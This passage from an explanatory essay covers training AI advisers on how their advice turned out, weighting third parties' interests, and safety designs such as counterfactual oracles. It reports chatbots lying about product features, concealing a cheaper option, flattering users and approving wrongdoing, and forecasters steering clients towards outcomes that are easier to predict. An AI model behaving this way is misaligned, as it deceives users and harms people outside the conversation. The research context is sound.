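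Trabelsi and colleagues did not test where the bias comes from. Enthusiasm about AI in the training text could explain it, even if the models have no attachment to their own kind. The effect on the student is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because a penalty aimed at selfishness would not correct a mistaken belief about salaries.

### Whether a model can lose anything

A person who loses her savings is worse off partly because she suffers. People disagree about whether a model can be worse off in this way. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Business Standard reported both positions in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*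 (2026). According to TechSpot, Suleyman later called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is also an argument against giving models self-interest, and it applies even if he is wrong about consciousness.

Arbel and colleagues set aside the dispute over whether AI can feel, because a fine can obstruct an agent's goals either way. They are right as far as changing behaviour goes. Training already changes what models do by penalising some answers, and nobody has to settle whether the penalty hurts. But the dispute matters to anyone who wants a model to dread bad results as a human adviser might. If Suleyman is right, the model would only produce the language of dread, as chatbots already do with sympathy. If he is wrong, the developer would have created something that suffers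 when its advice turns out badly for other people, even though a penalty in training might have improved the advice without that suffering.

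## Can a model be trained on how its advice turned out?

A developer can train a model on the results of its advice without making it care about money or fear bankruptcy. The developer could wait until the result is known and base the reward on that. A rating given at that point is called hindsight feedback. The model would still have nothing to lose, but what happened to users would affect what it recommends. Real results are hard to get. Researchers have mostly simulated them, and a few have begun to collect real ones.

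### Simulating the result before asking for a rating

In ordinary RLHF, raters judge a conversation as soon as it ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) add two steps before the rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A real or simulated user first acts on the advice, for example by buying a product. A world model, which predicts what will happen next, then simulates the result. The rater judges the conversation only after this simulation.

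In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and the shop's chatbot has information showing that none of the three sets on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of them did. A customer who believes this buys one and leaves a high rating. With hindsight simulation, she rates the chatbot after learning that the picture is not 8K, so the lie lowers its rating. A chatbot trained this way told the customer that none of the sets had 8K.

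To put this in symbols, let s be the true state of the world after the conversation, such as whether the television has 8K. Let z be the user's state of mind, including what she now believes, and let U be the benefit she eventually gets. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, which is the benefit she expects:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

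A rating after the simulation reflects the hindsight value:

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's estimate, P(s | w)

Here w is the information available to the world model. The user's state of mind affects both values, because it determines what she does. The foresight value also depends on how well she expects things to go, which the chatbot can change by what it tells her. The chatbot cannot change w, because Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

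This is why raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's score, even if the simulator makes mistakes. Suppose a purchase scores 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving without one scores 0. No set has 8K, but the simulator wrongly reports that one does a fifth of the time. If the chatbot lies and the customer buys, the average score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, however excited she was. Telling the truth scores 0. With immediate feedback, a customer who believed the lie would expect a score of 1.

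An inaccurate simulator can still teach bad advice. If the project that gains a client 6,000 or loses her 10,000 has a 0.3 chance of success, but the simulator puts it at 0.7, investing appears to be worth 1,200 to her on average when it really costs her 5,200. The model is then rewarded for getting her to invest, which it can do by giving her false hopes. So although the argument shows that hope earns no reward in itself, a model may still be rewarded for misleading people into choices that the simulator overrates.

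The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N further steps, the measured difference between two versions of a model is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in one step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If each month counts for 90% of the month before, a simulation of the bakery's first four months leaves out 66% of the total weight, and one of two years leaves out 8%. A bakery that looks healthy in its fourth month may therefore tell the rater little.

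### What hindsight changed in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each case the chatbot had access to the price and eight features of three options, and the user had to ask for this information. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger Llama model played the user who rated them and also served as the world model.

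The researchers measured true utility by what the user ended up with. A user who chooses nothing scores 0, and one who chooses an option without the required feature scores −1. A user who chooses an option with the feature scores the lowest available price for that feature divided by the price paid. If the cheapest television that plays 3D films costs $1,475 and the user buys another that does for $1,807, the score is 0.82.

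One chatbot trained with immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its users' true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight simulation, satisfaction was only 0.41 but utility was 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, less accurate one, utility was still 0.12, which supports their claim that the simulator doesn't have to be very good.

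They then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
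| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots and might have released the worse one. Among the worse chatbot's users, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the setting was very easy. It is simple to check whether a television has 8K, whereas a bakery may fail even if investing in it was sensible. The researchers paid participants $1.10 for about five minutes' work and assigned them their requirements, so nobody stood to lose real money. A model produced all the training ratings. Its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but people might agree less about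 career advice than about a missing feature. The chatbots were also far weaker than current ones.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits of hindsight training carry over to other tasks. On tests unrelated to shopping that measure whether a model invents facts, the chatbot with hindsight training averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version with ordinary RLHF.

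Hindsight training also failed to remove one kind of deception. In one simulation, a customer who could not see prices wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had such racks, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain, because the simulation showed her nothing about the dishwashers she had not bought. Liang and colleagues could correct this by showing raters every option's features, but users outside a simulation rarely learn about the options they missed.

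### Following advice and benefiting from it

Developers would not need to trust a simulator if they could collect real results. A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, shows that collecting them is feasible on a fairly large scale. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in a sample designed to represent the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. About 95% answered further questions two or three weeks later.

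At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. But the personal-matter group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's right after the conversation, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

The trial also shows why whether people follow advice is a poor measure of whether it helped them. People who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who did not, but the gap was the same in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice more and feel better later, whatever the chatbot tells them. Participants followed advice with serious possible consequences about as often as trivial advice. In an exploratory analysis, they also followed advice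 more often when GPT-4o had flattered them. A model rewarded when people follow its advice might therefore learn to flatter them.

Luettgau and colleagues relied on what participants reported, blocked any message that their software flagged as harmful, and had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Their results therefore show only that talking to GPT-4o about personal problems did no more for well-being than talking to it about gardening or football, not that its personal advice is useless.

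Business income is a more objective measure than mood. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* used it in a randomised trial in Kenya. Half of 640 small business owners got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp between May and November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The researchers detected no average effect on revenues or profits. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial appeared to improve, while weaker ones did worse, as Columbia Business School reports. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the adviser was harmless.

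Some developers already have a record of what users did after getting advice. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trained a shopping assistant on what people went on to buy and on corrections they made during the conversation. Each kind of feedback improved the assistant, and the two together worked better than either alone. But a purchase is better evidence that a customer followed the advice than that they benefited from it, since the customer who believed the lie about 8K also bought a television. Returns, or complaints a month later, would be a better guide to whether the advice was good.

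### How little a single result can teach

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decision deserves the credit or blame for a later result. The bakery might fail because the rent was too high, which a good adviser would have checked, or because the street outside was closed for a year. If the conversation had twenty messages, the result also does not show which of them mattered.

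Averaging many results removes much of the noise, but comparing two models can still take hundreds of results. Suppose the projects one model recommends succeed 70% of the time, and those another recommends succeed 60% of the time. With the same gain of 6,000 and loss of 10,000, the first model's clients gain 1,200 per project on average, and the second's lose 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a developer needs about 350 results from each model.

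Rare disasters are much harder to learn from. Suppose a piece of advice gains a family $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and costs it $200,000 in the other one. On average it loses them $1,010. The chance that 50 families follow it without a single disaster is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so about 60% of the time, a developer who observes 50 cases will see only gains, and training will make the advice more common. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, the developer needs about 300 cases. To tell whether a new version of the model has doubled the risk from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 results from each version. These are the losses that Taleb and Sandis worry about most, and the ones for which results are the weakest teacher.

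A company with millions of users could gather that many results, but only if users report them. Suppose half of all ventures succeed, and 30% of the owners who succeed report back, but only 10% of those who fail do. Then 75% of the reports will describe a success. The reports could instead overstate failure if angry users are the most likely to write. The company can correct for either bias only if it follows up with a random sample of users and persuades most of them to answer.

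The developer will also hear little about the options that users turned down, and this same gap undermines scoring rules when the client makes the decision. A possible remedy is again to choose partly at random, giving similar users different advice and comparing their outcomes, but that is defensible only when two answers seem equally good.

Delay is also a practical problem, because by the time the bakery has been open for two years, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. The developer can still use the old question, the old answer and the result to train a later model. But if the later model gives quite different answers, the results of the old ones may be of little use for correcting its mistakes.

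### Practice on delayed consequences

A model could learn from delayed results more easily if it could go through the same situation several times. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for this purpose. The model does the buying itself for 90 days instead of advising a buyer. Some of its mistakes are hard to see, because the records do not show customers who left when the shelves were empty, and a restaurant that receives less than it ordered starts ordering less only some weeks later.

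Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed rule for buying stock, which made $6,412 per quarter. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. In 21.4% of 323 quarters in which customers reacted to missed deliveries, the model wrote that orders were falling because it had delivered too little. It both wrote this and protected all its customers from further shortages within three days in only 3.7% of the 323. Telling a model how its decisions turned out is evidently not enough to make it change them.

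Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They restored a simulated business to its exact state on a morning late in the quarter and had the model finish the quarter four times. All four runs had the same history and the same luck, so any difference in profit came from the model's decisions. A run earned a reward if it made more profit than a stronger model had earlier made from the same morning. This does much to solve credit assignment, but it is possible only because a simulated business can start again from the same morning.

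They tested the trained model over 12 quarters in a business it had not seen. It withdrew its protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. Its average result improved by $1,489 (standard error $1,133). Both this improvement and the drop in large losses could be due to chance. The model still lost $4,495 per quarter on average, partly because it bought emergency stock at high prices to keep its promises to customers.

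The choice of reward mattered as well. When Bansal and colleagues rewarded profit in dollars, a run that broke down for technical reasons counted as a loss of $65,000, which made the other runs from the same morning look excellent by comparison, even if they had done badly. Rewarding a run for beating the earlier profit avoided this problem. But that reward gives the same score to a run that falls $100 short and one that ruins the business, so it would be a dangerous way to train a financial adviser.

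Simulators can also become less reliable during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposed ways to train language models, and another predicted how well each proposal would work. When the researchers left the predictor unchanged, its feedback was good at first but got worse as the first model learned to make different proposals. Similarly, a simulator of advice could judge today's answers well but misjudge the new kinds of answer that training on its judgements produces. Checking it against real results from time to time would help catch this.

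### Asking users again later

An easier way to get real results is to ask users what they think of the advice after they have acted. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. It prompts the user to rate a conversation about something like travel or shopping. It then monitors her Gmail account for a related message, such as a hotel booking, and prompts her to say whether she would now rate the conversation differently.

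Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. An immediate rating could not have captured the error, because the participant learned only later that the policy had been repealed.

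Eight people are too few to show how often such changes happen, and the average change was statistically significant for only one of the five qualities, trust. More than two-thirds of the conversations the extension recorded were about homework. Two days is long enough to judge advice about a recipe or a hotel, but too short for advice about a pension or a marriage. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they showed that developers can collect longitudinal feedback (repeated ratings of the same advice over time), but not that training on it improves advice.

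Collecting such feedback may require users to give up some privacy. The extension keeps the browsing history on the user's own computer and asks permission to share only the part between the conversation and the email, which is more careful than asking for everything in advance. But the software still has to look at people's email to find out how its advice turned out. For medical or financial advice, it would need even more sensitive records, and the users who refuse may differ from those who agree.

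### Proposals to train for long-term well-being

Several groups argued in 2026 that developers should reward longer-term benefit to the user instead of the user's approval. None of them reported training a model this way.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every provider to offer an opt-in mode that optimises for long-term well-being. It would measure delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals. Users could pick the model's role, from a "concierge" that does as they ask to a "coach" that challenges them. The model would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it. This answers much of the worry about paternalism. But people who most need to hear an objection may be the least likely to switch on a mode that raises one. Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment also found an objective chatbot less satisfying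 than an ordinary one.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that good answers can still do harm if people come to depend on them. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually declined as they used AI. Similarly, the woman might get excellent advice about every investment and never learn to read a balance sheet. Rating each piece of advice by its result would miss this harm, because each result would be good.

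Measuring such effects takes long studies. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for better measures of how people change, records of conversations over months, and training methods that use both. The researchers would measure a model's effects on its users, much as medical researchers measure a treatment's effects on patients. They also warn that participants drop out of long trials, that volunteers may differ from other users, and that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are reading.

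Well-being data of this kind would probably be more useful for choosing between models than for grading single answers. In the UK trial, people whose chatbot had personal information about them reported slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not. It took about 2,000 participants to detect that difference. A developer could run such a trial before releasing a new model and reject a version that left people worse off. But the developer could not tell from the averages which of the trial's thousands of answers had helped anyone, and training needs a reward for each answer.

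## How can a model be made to count people outside the conversation?

Hindsight feedback still comes from the user. The woman with the bakery can say two years later whether the advice was good for her, but nobody asks her husband, her friend or the bakery's employees. A model could therefore get high ratings for advice that helped her but harmed them.

### One side of a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where other members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of these posts. The Decoder describes one writer who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said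 that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being one of these writers and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticised them. Those who got support were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. In messages to the other person, 50% of those who got support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got criticism.

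Supportive replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, yet participants rated them higher and were more willing to use the same model again. If developers train on such ratings, they will teach models to overlook the person outside the conversation.

The experiments had no group that went without advice, so they can't show whether support made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. They also measured intentions rather than actions, and didn't include accounts from the other party to the real conflicts, who may have been partly to blame.

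### Dividing £97 with a charity

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it would go to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another participant and some with nobody.

Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with the model lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raising them by about £1.

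The model affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%. This comparison is fairer to the models than one with Reddit, where, as Maier and colleagues point out, people tend to be argumentative. (Cheng and colleagues did get similar results when they used paid online workers' judgements instead.)

When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 of 20 queries, both as a participant and as an adviser. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the model came to resemble those people by accommodating their views.

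A researcher who had only asked the model directly would have concluded that it puts the charity far ahead of the user and would urge people to give everything. To find out how much weight a model gives to other people when it advises someone, researchers have to measure its advice in conversation with a person who has a preference. The lower figure isn't necessarily worse advice, though, because people might ignore an adviser who told them to give away the whole prize, and a modest suggestion could raise more for the charity.

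The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared support with open criticism, whereas ChatGPT-5.5 in the other study hardly ever challenged anyone's plan. Perhaps an ordinary chatbot has little effect on what most people do, and only one that speaks up for the absent party would change it.

### Putting a weight on the friend

The simplest way to make a model count the friend is to include his interests in its reward. Suppose the woman did invest, the bakery is now struggling, and her contract lets her withdraw her remaining $40,000 at any time. If she takes it all now, the friend has to close and loses $50,000. If she takes it in instalments over a year, she expects to recover $35,000 and he loses $10,000. If she leaves it in, she expects to recover only $20,000, but he gains $10,000. A developer could score each option as

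score = her result + w × his result

where w is the weight on the friend. The table gives the scores in thousands of dollars.

| Recommendation | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw everything now | 40 | 15 | −10 |
| Withdraw in instalments | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| Leave the money in | 20 | 25 | 30 |

A model that gives no weight to the friend's interests would advise the woman to take all the money now. Let w be the weight the friend's interests get relative to the woman's. Instalments become the best option when 35 − 10w exceeds 40 − 50w, which is when w is above 0.125. Above 0.75, the best advice is to leave the money in. Two people who think the friend should count for a fifth and two-thirds as much as the woman would therefore both recommend instalments.

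In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tested such weights, which they call "caring coefficients", on software agents in small simulated worlds. In one world, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has a single key. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and loses 24 points for the time it took. The second agent can't finish its task and loses 123. If the first agent returns the key, it loses one more point and the second loses 90 fewer, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. The first agent waits and lets the second use the key first only if the weight is above 1, because by waiting it loses eight more points and the second loses eight fewer.

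Even a tiny weight on the interests of people outside the conversation prevents severe harm to them when avoiding it requires little sacrifice. The exact weight matters most when the user and those people have similar amounts at stake.

Some people would want an adviser to stop the woman from ruining her friend without telling her to subsidise him. Alamdari and colleagues have a version that penalises an agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gives it no credit for making them better off. In the bakery example, the friend's $10,000 gain then adds nothing to the score, so leaving the money in scores 20 whatever the weight. Instalments still score 25 when w is 1 and remain the best advice.

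A penalty like this depends heavily on the starting point used to measure the loss. If the bakery was going to close next month anyway, her withdrawal causes little of the friend's loss, but measuring the loss against his position today would attribute all of it to her.

When there are several outsiders, a developer must also choose how to combine their interests. In another simulation, an agent decides where to leave a doll that others want to play with. If it maximises their average benefit, it puts the doll near most of them. If it maximises the benefit to whichever agent would do worst, it puts the doll closer to the one furthest away. Under the penalty, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things harder for one of them. Giving one outsider too much weight can also hurt another. An agent that gave a garden owner's interests ten times the weight of its own built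 a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

These agents had access to the number of points each outcome was worth to the others. Alamdari and colleagues concede that they have no method for finding these values in realistic settings, and that one person's points may not be comparable with another's. Counting in dollars, as the bakery example does, makes the outcomes look comparable, but $10,000 may matter far more to the friend than to the woman.

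### Raters who speak for absent people

A developer could try to include the friend's side by extending hindsight simulation. One model would play the woman and another the friend, and both would rate the advice after seeing its simulated results. But the second model's only information about the friend would come from the woman's account. If she had promised him not to withdraw before the spring and left that out, the second model's rating would not take the promise into account.

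A simulated rater may also decide differently from the people it represents, even when it describes their opinions accurately. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models scenarios from earlier studies with human participants. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. The model had to give the kidney to the patient without this history, give it to the other patient, or have the choice made at random.

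Among the human participants, 67.6% chose the patient without the history. Models did so in 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% of answers without reasoning. Most models chose the lottery nearly every time, but exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the history.

Models rated patients with this kind of past about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42. But models rated it much more unfair to decide on that basis, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. In the reasoning the researchers examined, models that held the patient highly responsible usually acknowledged this and then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

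A lottery gives the two patients equal weight. Since both would benefit equally from the kidney, a weight of 0.99 on the former smoker and 1 on the other patient would be enough to send every kidney to the other patient. The large difference between people's choices and models' choices could therefore come from a very small difference in how they value the two patients.

Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the models are wrong, because there is no consensus that patients' behaviour should affect who gets treatment. The result is still a warning about simulated raters. A developer who checked only whether a model's judgments of responsibility matched people's would have found almost perfect agreement, but the model's decisions would still have differed from theirs.

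It is also unclear whether these models would recommend a lottery to someone with a stake in the answer, because the researchers had them respond as study participants, with no user to please. Given the result of the £97 experiment, a model that favours a lottery might well become less firm about it when talking to the mother of one of the patients.

### What the companies' principles say

Developers account for people outside the conversation largely through written principles. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, to create training examples and rank responses. A sentence in it about third parties can therefore influence training even though no third party rates the responses. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's answers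 "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals."

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) aims for Claude to be helpful to the people it works with "as well as to society". It distinguishes the people and companies whose instructions Claude follows from third parties, whose interests Claude should weigh but whose orders it doesn't take. In the bakery case, the friend can't tell Claude what to recommend, but Claude should take his interests into account.

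The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, included the goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", but the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach.

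OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider people outside the conversation, and they differ mainly in how. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He also notes that OpenAI has made "Control and communicate side effects" a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. The principle covers a model's own actions, so the change probably matters more for agents than for advice. Mowshowitz also reports Claude Opus's assessment that the change makes no practical difference.

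The new Model Spec, in an example Mowshowitz quotes, describes a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but should leave the decision to the user. The example considers the sender's regret, not the recipient's feelings. This kind of reflection doesn't protect outsiders whom the user will never care about, so they have to rely on the rules about harm.

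### Loyalty and fairness

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling treat alignment as a relation between an AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system that does exactly what its user wants can still be misaligned if it unfairly favours one of these parties at another's expense.

In the bakery case, a model that helps the woman withdraw everything at once, without mentioning what this will do to the friend, is loyal to her but arguably unfair to him. A model that refuses to discuss withdrawal because the friend's ruin might bring its developer bad press puts the developer's interests ahead of hers. If the model secretly gave the friend's interests a high weight and told her that leaving the money in was best for her, it would be fairer to him but would deceive her, and she might reasonably stop confiding in an adviser that did this.

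Human advisers often take sides openly. A lawyer negotiates for one client, which seems fair when the other side has a lawyer too. But the friend may have no adviser, or he may be consulting the same model. A legal duty of loyalty to the woman would make the model favour her even more.

Much of the conflict disappears if the model separates information from recommendation. It can tell the woman that withdrawing everything would be best for her finances but would probably close the bakery, and that withdrawing in instalments would cost her about $5,000 and save the friend $40,000. She can then decide how much weight to give the friend's interests. The supportive replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often lacked this kind of information about the other person. But the information doesn't protect the friend if she gives his interests no weight.

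### Who should set the weights?

If users set the weights, the friend depends entirely on the woman's goodwill, as he would if she had consulted nobody. If the developer sets them, one company's view of what people owe each other will affect millions of decisions, and the company has a commercial reason to side with the users who pay it.

Copying the public's judgement has problems too. In the kidney scenario, a model that did this would give priority to the patient without the history because two-thirds of participants preferred that, though most of the others favoured a lottery. The participants also came mainly from Western, educated populations. When doctors disagree about such cases, decisions vary between hospitals, but a widely used model could impose the majority's answer everywhere.

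Giving outsiders' interests a minimum weight that users can't switch off seems a reasonable compromise. As the example of the factory key shows, even a low minimum could prevent severe harm that is easy to avoid. The woman could still decide how generous to be beyond that. A low minimum would not settle cases like the kidney, where one patient can gain only if the other loses as much.

Whoever chooses the minimum should have to explain it to the people it affects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to be able to "identify, question, and address fairness concerns" about how AI treats them. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, according to the document's introduction. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that if Anthropic thinks the public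 will find the document inaccessible, it should have produced a version that suits them better.

Even a clear public document would give the friend little chance to object. He could read how much weight a model is supposed to give people like him, but he would not know that the woman had asked a model about his bakery, or what it told her.

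## Is an adviser that cares about outcomes more dangerous than one that does not?

Training on results and counting outsiders are both meant to make a model's advice depend on what happens to people afterwards. Several safety proposals instead call for an adviser with no interest in what happens after it answers, on the grounds that an adviser who prefers some results to others can bring them about by choosing what to say. The woman's brother, who would have to support the family if the bakery failed, might exaggerate the risk to stop her investing, while the neighbour who is moving abroad has no reason to. This difference matters more when the adviser is more persuasive.

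### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most advice contains a forecast, and people's reactions to a forecast can change the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give the example of a company that will make a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. If somebody does, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 is wrong because it produces a profit of 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. A forecaster who wants only to be accurate will therefore announce 10.5 and raise the profit by three-quarters.

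Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine a number that rises or falls by one at each step. If the published chance of a rise is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true chance. A forecaster who wanted the number to reach 10 could announce 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from zero, the number would reach 10 in 20 steps on average, and anyone who checked the forecasts would find no error.

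Even an adviser who cares about nothing except accuracy has a kind of stake, because he does better when his client's life is predictable. Decision scoring rules run into this problem, and Hudson illustrates it with an example that fits the bakery. Suppose the bakery has a 50% chance of success and a food truck has a 25% chance, and the woman will back whichever looks more likely to succeed. The adviser's score is the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happens, so scores closer to zero are better. If he is honest, she backs the bakery and he expects

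0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

If he tells her that the bakery's chance is only 20%, she backs the food truck and he expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The adviser does better by steering her to the worse venture, because its failure is easier to predict. Hudson gives an extreme version of this worry: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

Developers could accidentally produce an adviser that cares about outcomes. Hudson points out that a model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or that competition between companies might favour models whose forecasts come true, regardless of why they do.

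### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Occasionally, at random, the operators hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the result and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

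R = I × S

where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, which is a profit of 6 in the example. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because nothing that happens there affects its reward.

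This is especially useful for warnings. If an adviser warns that the bakery will close when its lease runs out, and the friend renews the lease in time, the warning was valuable even though the forecast was wrong. An adviser scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts would lower its score by giving that warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that forecasts of risk ought to be self-negating in this way.

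The design works less well for personal decisions. If the woman would not invest in the bakery without advice, a forecast of what happens when she gets none can't show how her investment would do. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where an oracle can usefully forecast whether a treatment will work only if people test the treatment when the forecast is hidden. Somebody would therefore have to invest in a few bakeries without seeing the advice.

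Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can be rewarded for real results because its safety comes from how little it can say. It picks from a short list of answers that people already consider harmless. If it picks a research project, for instance, the funders might back that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. A suitable list for the bakery would be "invest" and "don't invest". A chatbot that can write a thousand persuasive words has far more ways to influence her.

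### Two advisers in competition

Hudson's remedy has the client consult two forecasters without hiding any answers. She scores each on his accuracy minus the other's, so one can gain only what the other loses. For each option, she believes the forecast she likes better, then picks the option that looks best.

Suppose both forecasters put the bakery's chance at 20%. She backs the food truck, and if they agree about that too, both score zero. If one of them instead reports the bakery's true chance, she backs the bakery. He then expects −0.69 on the accuracy score and his rival expects −0.92, so he comes out about 0.22 ahead. A forecaster who exaggerates the food truck's chance to 90% will persuade her to back it, but he expects −1.75 against an honest rival's −0.56.

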